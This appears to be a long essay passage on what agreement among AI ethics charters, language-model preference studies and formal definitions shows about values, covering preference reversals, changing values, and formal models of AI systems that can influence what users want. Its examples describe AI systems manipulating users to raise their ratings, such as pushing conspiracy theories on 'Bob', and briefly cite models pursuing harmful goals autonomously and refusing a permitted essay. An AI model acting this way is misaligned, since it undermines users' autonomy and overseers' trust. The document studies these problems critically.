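Later reviews reached similar conclusions. In 2023 Nicholas Kluge Corrêa and colleagues reviewed 200 guidelines and identified at least 17 recurring principles, the most common being transparency, safety, fairness, privacy and accountability. *Artificial intelligence ethics guidelines for developers and users* accepts that guidelines converge to a large degree, but notes that people often struggle to match the growing number of practical AI ethics tools to the principles. It also cites Brent Mittelstadt's criticism that principles are not enough to deal with the practical problems.

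The charters are not independent either. Medical ethicists have used four principles since the 1970s: doing good, avoiding harm, respecting autonomy and justice. In 2018 a group led by the philosopher Luciano Floridi adopted these four for AI and added a fifth, explicability. People who write a new charter can read the earlier ones, and they gain little by leaving out a principle that nobody opposes, so agreement among charters may mostly show which words are safe to endorse.

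### Sharing a concept without sharing a conception

Rawls distinguished the concept of justice from conceptions of it. People can share the concept, agreeing for instance that just institutions make no arbitrary distinctions between people, but hold different conceptions because they disagree about which distinctions are arbitrary. Northpointe and ProPublica could both sign a charter that calls for fair risk scores, because they share the concept of fairness. A formal specification has to choose a conception, since a computer can't calculate a score from the word "fair".

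In 1956 the philosopher W. B. Gallie suggested that some concepts will always produce such disputes, and he called these concepts "essentially contested". His examples included art, democracy and social justice. He imagined a sport in which teams play in different styles and the champions are whichever team plays best, with no points or judges to decide. Each team's supporters try to convince everyone else that its style is best. They are arguing about the same thing and none of them is confused, but nothing in the sport could end the argument.

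Gallie thought real concepts behave like this if they meet several conditions. Applying the concept to something praises it. The thing praised has several parts, which people can reasonably weigh differently, and the standard can change as circumstances do. People on each side know that others disagree, and they all trace the concept back to an example they admire. The last condition is meant to ensure that they disagree about one concept rather than use one word for two.

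Fairness seems to meet most of these conditions. It is a term of praise, and it combines equal treatment, need, effort and following the rules, which people weigh differently. If Gallie is right about such concepts, we should expect shared principles, but they give no reason to expect a shared definition.

It is hard, though, to show that a dispute can never end, and not just that it hasn't ended yet. In 1935 someone could have pointed out that Gödel rejected Church's definition of computability and wrongly concluded that the concept was essentially contested. But logicians already agreed about particular cases, whereas supporters of rival conceptions of fairness often don't.

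Gabriel is more hopeful. He borrows Rawls's idea of an overlapping consensus, in which people with different moral and religious beliefs support the same principles for their own reasons. He suggests human rights as a candidate, since people in several traditions have defended them. A Christian may oppose torture because God made everyone in his image, and a Buddhist because of the suffering it causes. They agree about a real class of cases for different reasons, so refuting one reason would not refute the other.

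People who accept the same principles for different reasons may still disagree about new cases. The philosopher Jacques Maritain reported that members of a committee on human rights in the 1940s agreed about the rights "on condition no one asks us why". That is a sensible way to draft a declaration, but people need to know why a right matters to decide whether it covers, say, a program that guesses someone's illness from her shopping. In any case, Gabriel wants principles that people could accept as legitimate, and does not claim that their agreement proves the principles true.

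### Do AI models have the same preferences?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, will answer questions about almost any case, so researchers can compare them much more thoroughly than charters. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, made 23 models choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot and AI systems gaining the right to own property. They then looked for utilities that would explain each model's choices. Because a model may answer the same question differently each time, they represented the utility of an outcome by a bell curve with a mean μ and a variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is then

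Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard bell-shaped variable is below z. If the means are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, for example, the model chooses x about 84% of the time.

Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models had more similar utilities. They measured similarity on a scale from 1, when two models' utilities rise and fall in proportion, to −1, when they are exact opposites. They suspect that the models grow alike because developers train them on overlapping data.

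Part of the trend may be due to noise. In the same experiments, less capable models were less decisive and more often had circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Their utilities may therefore differ mainly because their answers are so noisy. Similarly, two thermometers that display random numbers will start to agree as someone repairs them, even if the temperature of the room never changes.

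Mazeika and colleagues found that the models' political preferences were tightly clustered. They called this agreement a bias, not a sign that the models are right, and proposed retraining models to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly.

### What forced choices leave out

These experiments made the models choose A or B, with no neutral option. In one result, GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, appeared to value one Japanese life as much as roughly ten American ones. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, asked GPT-4o to compare lives in the same 11 countries on two scales. It favoured some countries over others on a four-point scale without a neutral option, but chose "no preference" in every comparison on a five-point scale that had one.

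This criticism concerns the comparison of lives and doesn't directly test whether models grow more alike. But it raises the possibility that forced choices partly record how a model breaks ties. If so, some of the agreement between models could arise because they break ties the same way when they have no preference.

In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) found that such ties are common. They asked 24 models to compare 16 values in pairs and allowed them to answer "equal preference" or "depends". These two answers made up 48% to 100% of responses, depending on the model. Like Leila, who can't rank accounting against skydiving, a model may have no complete ranking, even though forced choices produce one.

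Mahajan and colleagues ranked one large model's values from its forced choices on abstract questions. The ranking had a correlation of only about 0.2 with the model's choices in concrete dilemmas. The correlation rose to about 0.7 when they allowed neutral answers to the abstract questions and left them out of the ranking, because the remaining answers were more informative. When they also allowed neutral answers in the dilemmas, the correlation for many models fell to around zero or below because so few definite choices remained.

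Models' answers can also depend on the language of the question. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) put 18 dilemmas to eight models in two languages. Changing the language shifted the models' choice profiles by about 0.20 on average and flipped between two and six of the choices. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) found that a single ranking of a model's preferences could predict about 94% of its further choices, on average across seven models, but reports a gap between these preferences and the models' behaviour. So a model's answers can be very consistent without reliably predicting what it will do.

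### Similar profiles, different answers

Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) report even closer agreement in *Knowing But Not Doing*. They wrote questions based on 3,000 requests for advice on Reddit. Each question offered four actions that expressed different values, such as security, benevolence or power. Five American and five Chinese models answered the questions. The researchers calculated how often each model chose each of ten values, and the correlation between any two models was at least 0.99. The correlation between pairs of people ranged from −0.79 to 0.98.

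These figures compare overall profiles, not answers to particular questions. Two judges who each convict half of their defendants have the same profile, even if they disagree about every defendant. Noise also exaggerates the contrast with people. Each person answered about 107 questions, so if someone chose a value 10% of the time, chance alone would typically move that share by about 3 percentage points. Most of the models answered 15,000 questions, which reduces the effect of chance to about a quarter of a point. When Huang and colleagues averaged 47 people's choices, the result correlated at 0.99 with the models' average.

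The models also gave similar answers to a standard questionnaire about values, but these answers had a correlation of only about 0.3 with their choices in the dilemmas. At least one of the two measures must therefore miss much of what it is supposed to capture, even though the models agree closely with one another on both.

Requests designed to make values conflict produce much more disagreement. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated over 300,000 such requests for *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*. For example, one user wants a paragraph promising his board, without caveats, that a new computer system will halve costs. Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI responded, and the researchers scored how strongly each response favoured each value. At least two models differed significantly on more than 220,000 requests, and most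 of the models diverged on more than 70,000.

The differences were often between developers. For instance, Anthropic's models gave more weight to ethical responsibility and OpenAI's to efficiency. This is consistent with *Knowing But Not Doing*, because models can choose each value equally often overall and still resolve particular conflicts differently. *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?* (2026) found another broad similarity. All ten models it tested, from nine developers, gave acts concerning sanctity the lowest average rating, but eight rated authority highest and the other two rated loyalty highest.

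Zhang and colleagues also tested OpenAI's model specification, the document that sets out how the company's models should behave. They asked three models, one of which was also being tested, to judge whether responses from five OpenAI models complied with it. All five failed on 1.1% of requests chosen at random, but on 5.1% of those where their responses differed most. If five quite different responses all break the rules, the rules may leave no acceptable response.

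The judges agreed with each other on only 68% to 77% of responses. In one case, a parent wanted a home-schooling science course that left out evolution and climate change. One judge accepted the course because everything in it was true, and another rejected it because leaving out established theories made it inaccurate. Both judges were applying the same written requirement for accuracy, but they had different conceptions of what accuracy is.

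Models can also agree on a response that conflicts with their specification. All the OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. Zhang and colleagues count this as a violation, because the specification tells models to present views from anywhere on the spectrum of opinion. The models' agreement doesn't show that they were right and the specification was wrong, since the same company trained them all.

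### One witness heard ten times

Agreement among models from different companies also has shared causes. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) provides data for estimating how much this matters. The study gave 500 moral questions to people and models, with three people answering each question. Three leading models, from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, each matched the majority of the people on about 88.6% of the questions, and each other on 91.2%.

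Each question had two possible answers, so two models that both depart from the majority must agree with each other. If they departed independently, both would do so on about 0.114², or 1.3%, of the questions, and they would agree on about 80%. To agree on 91.2%, both must depart on about 7%, five times as many. Shared training could explain this. So could a few questions on which three people happened to form an unusual majority, in which case the models might be right. Either way, it would be a mistake to count the models' answers as independent evidence.

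The models also gave similar reasons to one another, much more so than people did. For each act they judged wrong, people and models chose from ten moral principles, such as harm, promise-keeping and respect. Machidon and colleagues measured the overlap between two lists by dividing the number of principles they shared by the number that appeared in either. The average was 0.69 between leading models, 0.42 between people, and 0.35 between a person and a model. A person's reasons therefore overlapped only somewhat less with a model's than with another person's. However, a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its answer.

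Forecasts, unlike moral judgements, can eventually be checked against events. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions with known answers, and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. Some correlation is inevitable, since a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. Two forecasters who gave every event a 50% chance would have perfectly correlated errors without copying anything. The paper still gives good reasons to expect shared mistakes. The companies train their models on much of the same internet data, use similar designs, and refine the models with similar kinds of human feedback.

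Whether shared training data is a problem depends on what researchers want to know. If they want to know what people who write on the internet tend to approve of, the models can learn the answer from that data. Even then, agreement among ten models trained on the same text is closer to one piece of evidence than to ten. If researchers want to know what is good, the models could also have learned any prejudice that is common in the text. A better test would be to train models separately on writing from societies that had little contact with each other, and compare their answers on cases that none of the texts discuss.

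### What evolution would explain anyway

People's moral judgements also have common causes. Almost everyone thinks that parents should look after their children and that people should return favours. The philosopher Sharon Street argued in 2006 that evolution explains such judgements whether or not they are true. People who felt they should care for their children left more surviving descendants, so the feeling spread. Charles Darwin had suggested that if people grew up in the same conditions as hive bees, unmarried women would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers, and presumably these women would also agree with one another.

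Street directed her argument at moral realists, who hold that there are moral truths that don't depend on what anyone thinks or feels. If evolution pushed people's judgements in directions that had nothing to do with these truths, it would be an extraordinary coincidence if the judgements were true. She compared this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides determine where the boat goes. Realists might instead say that our ancestors survived because they could detect moral truths. But caring for children helps a family line survive whether or not it is a duty, so the truth adds nothing to the biological explanation.

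The philosopher David Enoch replied that moral judgements could match moral truths without either causing the other. Suppose survival is at least somewhat good. Evolution leads people to value what helps them survive, and much of that is good. People's judgements would then tend to be roughly right, even though evolution did not select them for being true.

This reply assumes that survival is good, which is the kind of judgement evolution would have given us anyway. Enoch can answer that any defence of our abilities has to use some of them. For example, people can't show that their eyes are reliable without looking at anything. That seems a fair reply to the claim that realists can't explain how moral knowledge is possible. But it doesn't make agreement independent evidence, because people would agree that survival is good whether or not it was.

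Agreement would be more informative about judgements that evolution seems unlikely to favour, such as the view that a stranger's suffering on another continent matters as much as a neighbour's. Far fewer people accept this view than believe that parents should look after their children. Those who accept it may have taken it from the same religions, books and political movements, so we would also need to check whether people without those influences reached the same view.

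## What becomes of convergence when values are not settled in advance?

Evolution and shared culture can make people agree about values whether or not they are right. There may also be nothing yet for them to be right about, because people's values are sometimes unsettled. Asking someone about a preference may create it, an experience may change what they care about, and careful reflection may lead them to different conclusions depending on how it proceeds.

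### Preferences that depend on the question

Consider two bets:

- The safe bet gives a 0.99 chance of winning $4 and a 0.01 chance of losing $1.
- The long shot gives a 0.33 chance of winning $16 and a 0.67 chance of losing $2.

On average, the safe bet pays $3.95 and the long shot pays $3.94. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, gave 173 students six pairs of bets like this one. The students first chose which bet in each pair they would rather play, and about an hour later they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. Someone with a settled preference should ask more for the bet she would rather play. But 127 of the students (73%) put a higher price on the long shot every time they had chosen the safe bet.

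Lichtenstein and Slovic think the reversals happen because people who name a price start from the amount they could win and don't adjust it downwards enough. People who choose between two bets have no such starting point, so the chance of winning matters more to them. Indifference doesn't explain the reversals, because students who reversed their preference had rated it just as strong as students who didn't. Carelessness doesn't explain them either, because it would have produced reversals in both directions, and 83% of the students never chose a long shot and then put a higher price on the safe bet.

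The students only imagined playing. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1972), in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, repeated the experiment with real money in a Las Vegas casino, where 44 people completed the game. They chose the safer bet 229 times, and on 185 of those occasions (81%) they later put a higher price on the long shot. The game also included unfavourable bets, which players could pay to avoid. In 76% of the cases where players chose the bet with the bigger possible loss, they later offered more to avoid it than to avoid the other bet. A wish to keep playing could explain the high prices on the long shots, but it would have made this second result less likely.

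People may not mind the inconsistency. In a transcript from Lichtenstein and Slovic, a student chose the bet with better odds three times and valued it at 400 points each time, but valued the other bet at 500, 650 and 550. When Lichtenstein asked whether he was satisfied with his bids and his choices, he said yes.

One interpretation is that the students had a settled preference and the prices they named misrepresented it. In 1972 Lichtenstein and Slovic leaned this way, writing that people's shortcuts can do an injustice to their underlying values. Slovic went further in *The construction of preference* (1995), arguing that people often construct a preference when asked for it. He wondered in what sense preferences exist if different ways of asking produce different orderings.

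Suppose ten teams model a student's preferences from the prices he puts on things, and another ten model them from his choices. The teams within each group will agree, but the two groups will contradict each other. Someone who knew only about the first group might think those teams had discovered what he really wants.

Moral judgements are also somewhat unstable. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney when only one was available. They analysed the answers of 404 people who completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks. Six of the comparisons came up twice in every session, and on average people changed their answers to these 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the comparison. Answers changed more often when each patient had several points in their favour.

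Most answers stayed the same, which suggests that people do not invent their moral views from scratch each time. But when a person's answers change, it is unclear which answer a specification should match. Keswani and colleagues found signs that some people came to consider fewer factors over time, while others seemed to vary at random. The same change in answers can come from further thought or from tiredness.

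### Values that depend on the route

The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience transformative if people can't know what it is like until they have it, and it also changes what they care about. Her best-known example is having a child. Someone deciding whether to have one can't accurately imagine life as a parent. If she goes ahead, her preferences as a parent will differ from the ones she had when she made the decision.

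Reflection can have a similar effect, even without any new experience. Suppose Nora gives the interests of strangers a weight of 0.5, where 0 would mean ignoring them and 1 would mean counting them as much as her family's. An argument for impartiality moves her halfway from wherever she is to 1. An argument for loyalty moves her halfway to 0. The result depends on which she hears first:

impartiality first: 0.5 → 0.75 → 0.375

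loyalty first: 0.5 → 0.25 → 0.625.

Nora starts from the same place and hears the same arguments in both cases. Their order may matter because the first argument changes what she cares about, and so how the second one strikes her. This may not be irrational. Order would make no difference if the arguments were evidence about some fact and she followed the rules of probability, but moral arguments may not work like evidence.

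This is a problem for any specification that defines people's values as the result of idealised reflection, as coherent extrapolated volition does. The designer has to choose an order for the arguments or a way to average over all orders. Ten designers who made the same choice would get the same answer, but their agreement wouldn't show that Nora had an answer before they chose.

### Which self should judge?

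Suppose Hana loves living in the city but could move to a remote farm, where she would gradually come to prefer quiet. The table shows the value of each option by her current standards and by the standards she would have after moving.

| Option | Present standards | Later standards |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in the city | 5 | 5 |
| Move to the farm | 2 | 9 |

If Hana's present standards decide, she should stay. She should also stay if the rule is that neither self may lose, because moving takes her present self from 5 to 2. If her later standards decide, she should move. Adding up the scores also favours moving, by 11 to 10.

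Two rules favour each option, but the four results are not independent evidence. The rule that neither self may lose agrees with her present standards because it gives her present self a veto here. The sum agrees with her later standards only because of the units, which are as arbitrary between her two selves as they are between two people. If we halved the later self's numbers, staying would win by 7.5 to 6.5.

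Judging by the standards Hana will have after the decision doesn't help either, because she will be glad of whichever choice she makes. If she stays, she will keep her present standards and prefer the city by 5 to 2. If she moves, she will prefer the farm by 9 to 5.

### Eight formal answers

Hana's problem becomes harder if somebody else can influence what she comes to want. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study AI systems that can do this. They replace the single reward function R of an ordinary decision-process model with a family of reward functions, R_θ, where θ stands for everything about a person's state of mind that affects how she evaluates things. An action can change θ as well as the outside world. They call a problem normatively ambiguous if no policy is best under every reward function the person could come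 to have.

In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. By his present standards, showing him one is worth −100. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and by his new standards each further one is worth 100. If leaving him alone is worth 0 and the system adds up his evaluations as they occur, three conspiracy theories in a row score

−100 + 100 + 100 = 100,

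so the system converts him.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight formal notions of what it would mean to serve a person whose preferences can change.

| Notion | Standards that evaluate each step | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those the person has at that step | Favours making people easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | Those the person has at the end | Ignores what earlier selves wanted |
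| Initial reward | Those the person has at the start | Can stop people changing their minds, or make their later selves miserable |
| Natural shifts | Those the person would have had without the system | Gives up on helping people improve their standards, and can still influence them |
| Constrained real-time reward | Those at that step, but the system may not affect how they develop | Often allows only doing nothing |
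| Myopic reward | Those at that step, with no thought for later steps | Can still influence people, and makes the system less capable |
| Privileged reward | One set that the designers consider correct | The designers have to decide which |
| ParetoUD | All those the person could come to have, none of which may rate the result below inaction | Often allows only doing nothing |

A system that sticks to a person's initial standards gains nothing by replacing them, but following them can still go badly. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. The system will push him into poetry and keep him there, although his later self rates every step at −10. And if Bob already believes in conspiracy theories when the system learns his standards, it will keep him believing. Asking Bob again later won't necessarily help, since he will ask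 for more of the same.

A system that looks only one step ahead can also go wrong. It will keep choosing misleading headlines because they get clicks now, even though they make people trust the next recommendation less.

The last notion in the table, ParetoUD, is the most cautious. It allows only policies that every one of a person's possible selves finds at least as good as doing nothing. From these, it selects one that can't be improved for one self without becoming worse for another. This would rule out converting Bob and would keep Hana in the city. But it would also rule out much education and therapy, because some self usually objects.

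Carroll and colleagues conclude that every notion they considered either leads to undesirable influence in some cases or is too cautious to be practical. Their examples are simple, so they show that each notion can fail but not how often. They also assume that the system knows all the reward functions and how those functions change. This makes the result more worrying, since even perfect knowledge of what Bob would want in every state of mind doesn't determine what to do.

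The eight notions can disagree even when all of a person's possible selves agree, because, as Carroll and colleagues point out, real-time reward can fail in that case. Suppose nagging someone makes her rate everything 10 points higher from then on, perhaps because she becomes desperate to please. She rates nagging at −1 and peace at 0 before the change, and at 9 and 10 afterwards. Both selves prefer peace to nagging, but a system that adds up her ratings as they occur will nag her once to get the higher ratings.

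The mathematics may also leave out what matters most. If the system offered Bob piano lessons that he hated at first and came to love, the numbers could be the same as for the conspiracy theories, yet many people would find the lessons acceptable and the conspiracy theories outrageous. Carroll and colleagues accept that the formal structure alone may sometimes be insufficient to identify the correct notion. If so, ten researchers could agree about the same structure and all leave out the difference between teaching and indoctrination.

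### If there may be no right answer

The earlier example with Maya and Tom assumed that one of eleven possible definitions was right. Suppose instead that there is a 0.5 chance that none of them is right, because the informal notion doesn't determine an answer. If there is a right answer, Maya and Tom work independently and agree with probability 0.275, as before. If there isn't, the assumptions they share lead them to the same definition 30% of the time. This gives

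agree, and a right answer exists: 0.5 × 0.275 = 0.1375

agree, and no right answer exists: 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15.

Given that they agree, the probability that a right answer exists is 0.1375 / 0.2875, or about 0.48, and the probability that they have found it is 0.5 × 0.25 / 0.2875, or about 0.43.

Their agreement raises the probability that each is right above 0.25, where it stood before they compared definitions. But it slightly lowers the probability that there is a right answer at all, which was 0.5, because two people with similar assumptions are a little more likely to agree when there is no right answer than when there is one.

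Adding a third person with the same assumptions lowers both probabilities. If those assumptions would lead all three to the same definition 30% of the time even when there is no right answer, both fall to about 0.3 once all three agree.

So we need to know how often people would agree if there were no right answer. If the figure were 3% rather than 30%, agreement between Maya and Tom would raise the probability that a right answer exists to 0.90, and the probability that they had found it to 0.82. Researchers could try to estimate this figure by asking people with the same training to formalise a made-up notion with no established meaning. If they often produced the same definition, their agreement about fairness would be weaker evidence that a right answer exists.

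### Agreements that create values

Drivers in Britain agree that they should drive on the left. Before people adopted a rule, neither side of the road was correct. Their agreement made the left correct, and anyone who now drives on the right is doing something wrong. But nobody would take the agreement as evidence that the left was correct beforehand.

Formal definitions of values can work in the same way. Suppose a city's schools all adopt one formula for allocating places fairly, and parents rely on it when they decide where to live. A school that then ignored the formula would be treating those parents unfairly, even if a different formula would have been just as good at the start. The agreement gives the schools a new reason to follow the formula, but it doesn't show that the formula matched what people meant by a fair allocation before the schools adopted it.

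One way to tell the difference is to ask whether people would have made a mistake if they had agreed on something else. British drivers would not have made a mistake by choosing to drive on the right. But if every logician had adopted primitive recursion as the definition of computability, the definition would still have been too narrow. People in many societies agreed for centuries that slavery was acceptable, but their agreement didn't make it acceptable.

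Most disputed values probably lie between driving and slavery. A formula that gave every school place to children whose surnames begin with A would be unfair however many schools adopted it. Among the formulas that aren't obviously unfair, there may be no best one until people choose. If fairness is an essentially contested concept, choosing a formula would be one way to live with the dispute.

A shared definition can also change the judgements that people later use to check it. Children who grow up with the city's formula may find its results obviously fair. A survey twenty years later might then show close agreement between the formula and people's intuitions, even if one taken when the schools adopted it would have shown very little. Only judgements that people made before the formula, or without knowing about it, are an independent check.

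### Discovered or constructed?

Moral realists can reply that what is good may be settled even if people's preferences are not. People's guesses about the height of a mountain vary with the phrasing of the question, but the mountain stays the same height. Perhaps one of Hana's two possible lives is better whatever she comes to prefer. This is a fair reply if "values" means what is good, but it doesn't help someone who wants to formalise what Hana prefers, since her preferences do change.

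The reply also makes it harder to explain how people know what is good. If students can't give a consistent answer about a bet worth about $4, it would be surprising if their views about harder questions reliably matched a truth that doesn't depend on them. Spizzirri (2026) observes in *The Specification Trap* that realism turns specifying values into estimating them, that realists disagree radically about which moral facts there are, and that nobody would know when an estimate had succeeded.

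The philosopher Michael Smith connected values more closely to desires in *The Moral Problem* (1994). On his account, what someone has reason to do is what she would want herself to do if she were fully rational, which includes having all the relevant true beliefs and no false ones. He argued that when people talk about such reasons, they assume that all fully rational people would have the same desires about what to do in any given situation. He accepted that there would be no such reasons if they didn't, but he was hopeful that they would, partly because people who argue about morality often do come to agree.

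This gives convergence a more important role than it had for computability. Agreement among fully rational people would be part of what makes something right, as well as evidence that it is. But we have no fully rational people to consult, so we can only use actual agreement as evidence of what they would agree about. That evidence is good if people were persuaded by arguments, but poor if they agree because of a shared upbringing.

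It is hard to say what full rationality requires without assuming the result. If it requires only true beliefs and consistent desires, a sadist can be fully rational. Adding a concern for other people would exclude him, but then the definition would contain some of the values it was supposed to produce. Similarly, anyone who claims that a fully rational Nora would reach the same weight whichever argument she heard first needs a reason other than wanting the answers to converge.

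Constructivists, such as the philosopher Christine Korsgaard, hold that moral truths are the results of a rational procedure and don't exist independently of it. People can still discover these truths, just as they can discover the largest prime number below one million, which was determined long before anyone calculated it. If the right procedure has a single result, people who work it out separately and get the same answer have evidence that they followed it correctly.

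But their agreement isn't evidence that they chose the right procedure. Spizzirri points out that Korsgaard, Scanlon and the philosopher Jürgen Habermas favour different procedures and disagree about their results. He also thinks people might reach different conclusions by the same procedure after AI has changed their world.

A more modest constructivist could treat as settled only what every acceptable route has in common. Whichever argument Nora hears first, she ends up giving strangers a weight from 0.375 to 0.625, so she should count strangers for something, but less than her family. The exact weight remains open, and she could settle it by committing to one or by agreeing on one with other people. Agreement between routes is useful evidence because it shows which of her conclusions don't depend on the order in which she heard the arguments. Someone would still have to decide which routes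 are acceptable, and a third argument could widen the range.

### Should a specification stay open to revision?

If values keep changing, any specification that people write down may eventually be out of date. Spizzirri argues that this is the central weakness of attempts to align AI systems with human values. He combines three problems:

- Facts about what people choose don't establish what they ought to choose.
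- Values are plural and have no common measure, so no consistent formal object represents them completely.
- An AI system changes the world it operates in, so a fixed description of values will stop fitting that world.

The last of these is the most original part of his argument. Suppose developers build an assistant that always asks for consent, which they define as explicit approval. People come to trust the assistant and then approve things they would never have approved without that trust. Explicit approval used to go together with freely given consent, but now people give approval without freely consenting, and the original specification can't distinguish the two.

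Spizzirri thinks specifications fail when they close, meaning that they stop updating in response to the process they govern. He distinguishes four kinds of closure, which concern a system's parameters, its objective, human oversight of it, and the concepts it uses to interpret values. On his definition, a system is closed if its objective and its concepts are both fixed, even if its parameters keep changing. He argues that regular retraining isn't enough, because it only replaces one fixed target with "a fresher dead snapshot". He considers fixed specifications adequate for tools that do a narrow job under supervision, but not for highly capable autonomous systems.

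The argument from changing circumstances is convincing, as the case of the landowners and the aeroplanes illustrates, but the other two problems apply to both open and closed specifications. A system that learns continuously still has to derive what people ought to do from what they do, and it still has to act when values conflict. Spizzirri admits that openness solves neither problem, though he thinks it stops a temporary mistake from becoming permanent.

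Separating open from closed is also harder than it first appears. Suppose some flatmates adopt the rule "Follow whatever we most recently agreed". The wording never changes, but what the rule requires changes with each new agreement. Similarly, a Turing machine with a fixed table can run a program that rewrites itself. So a formal specification can stay the same and still respond to changes in what people value.

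Spizzirri could reply that the flatmates' rule relies on a fixed concept of agreement, which they will also need to revise if one of them starts bullying the others into agreeing. That is true, but they will then need a standard for telling improvements from changes for the worse. If that standard is fixed, part of the specification is closed. If there are no limits on changing it, the bully can change it too. It therefore seems better to ask which parts of a specification should be open, and who may change them, than whether it should be open at all.

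People sometimes have good reasons to settle a question in advance. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she asks it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. An assistant that always follows the latest instruction could not help her keep to her earlier decision. Constitutions protect some rights from simple majorities for much the same reason.

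The evidence for Spizzirri's view is limited so far. He cites Lynch and colleagues, who found that leading AI models pursued harmful goals more often when acting autonomously with tools than ordinary tests had suggested. That is consistent with his theory, but it doesn't show that closure was the cause, because the research included no open system for comparison. An open system might have done worse. In Bob's case, a system that constantly updated its picture of what he wants would become more confident with every conspiracy theory he enjoyed. Spizzirri accepts that open systems might be manipulated or drift from human values, and he says it is an open question whether anyone can build a satisfactory one.

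He also appeals to convergence, saying that four independent lines of evidence (philosophical, mathematical, developmental and neuroscientific) support his diagnosis. But he assembles all four in his planned series of six papers, so the same assumptions could easily have shaped them all. He also cites researchers who reached related conclusions separately. Their work is better support, though some of their results concern different problems, such as how long it takes to verify that a system is safe.

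### Telling revision from manipulation

Suppose developers train Alice's assistant to make her as satisfied as possible in the long run. It might learn that calming her worries about her health works better than encouraging her to eat well. In the end she eats badly, feels no guilt and is sincerely satisfied. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) makes the general point that we can't tell whether a system respects people's agency or shapes what they come to want just from the fact that it satisfies their expressed preferences.

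The obvious test is whether the person approves of the change, but the result depends on when she is asked. If she has to approve beforehand, the test rules out many changes that people are later grateful for, such as coming to enjoy difficult music. If she only has to approve afterwards, the test allows Bob's conversion.

Another test is based on how the influence works, since a new fact about heart disease gives Alice a better reason to change her mind than a soothing tone of voice does. One could ask whether the influence would still have worked if she had fully understood it. An assistant that told her "I'm reassuring you because you give me better ratings when you aren't worried" would probably fail to reassure her. A doctor who explained why a risk was smaller than she had thought could say exactly what he was doing and still reassure her. The test isn't perfect, because some advertisements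 work on people who know how advertising works, and a good teacher's enthusiasm may make pupils enthusiastic without giving them any reasons.

It also matters whether a person can change her mind again. Delacroix (2018), in *Taking Turing by surprise?*, worries that computer systems that spare people moral effort could leave them unable to question their own practices, much as muscles waste away without exercise. She suggests that systems for helping people make decisions should regularly jolt them out of their habits. On this view, part of what is wrong with Bob's conversion is that the system keeps showing him conspiracy theories and never anything that might lead him to reconsider. But people can also make it harder to change course without being manipulated, for example by making a lifelong promise.

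People's preferences about how their own preferences change might help. Alice could say she welcomes accurate information about her health but doesn't want anyone to calm her down just to keep her happy. Carroll and colleagues note that their model can't express such preferences directly and suggest extending it. Spizzirri objects that these preferences are values too, so they can conflict in the same ways. They can also change under influence. Still, this approach seems the most promising in cases like Alice's, because she can state such a preference before she talks to the assistant, and others can check whether the assistant respected it.

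*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that a population's values change through cultural drift, new generations and sudden changes in circumstances. If hundreds of millions of people talk to the same few AI models every day, those models could also change people's values, perhaps moving them towards whatever specification the developers had built in. Researchers who later formalised those values separately could find that their results matched the specification almost perfectly. They would need records of what people valued before using the models, or people who had never used them, to tell whether the specification had been right or merely influential.
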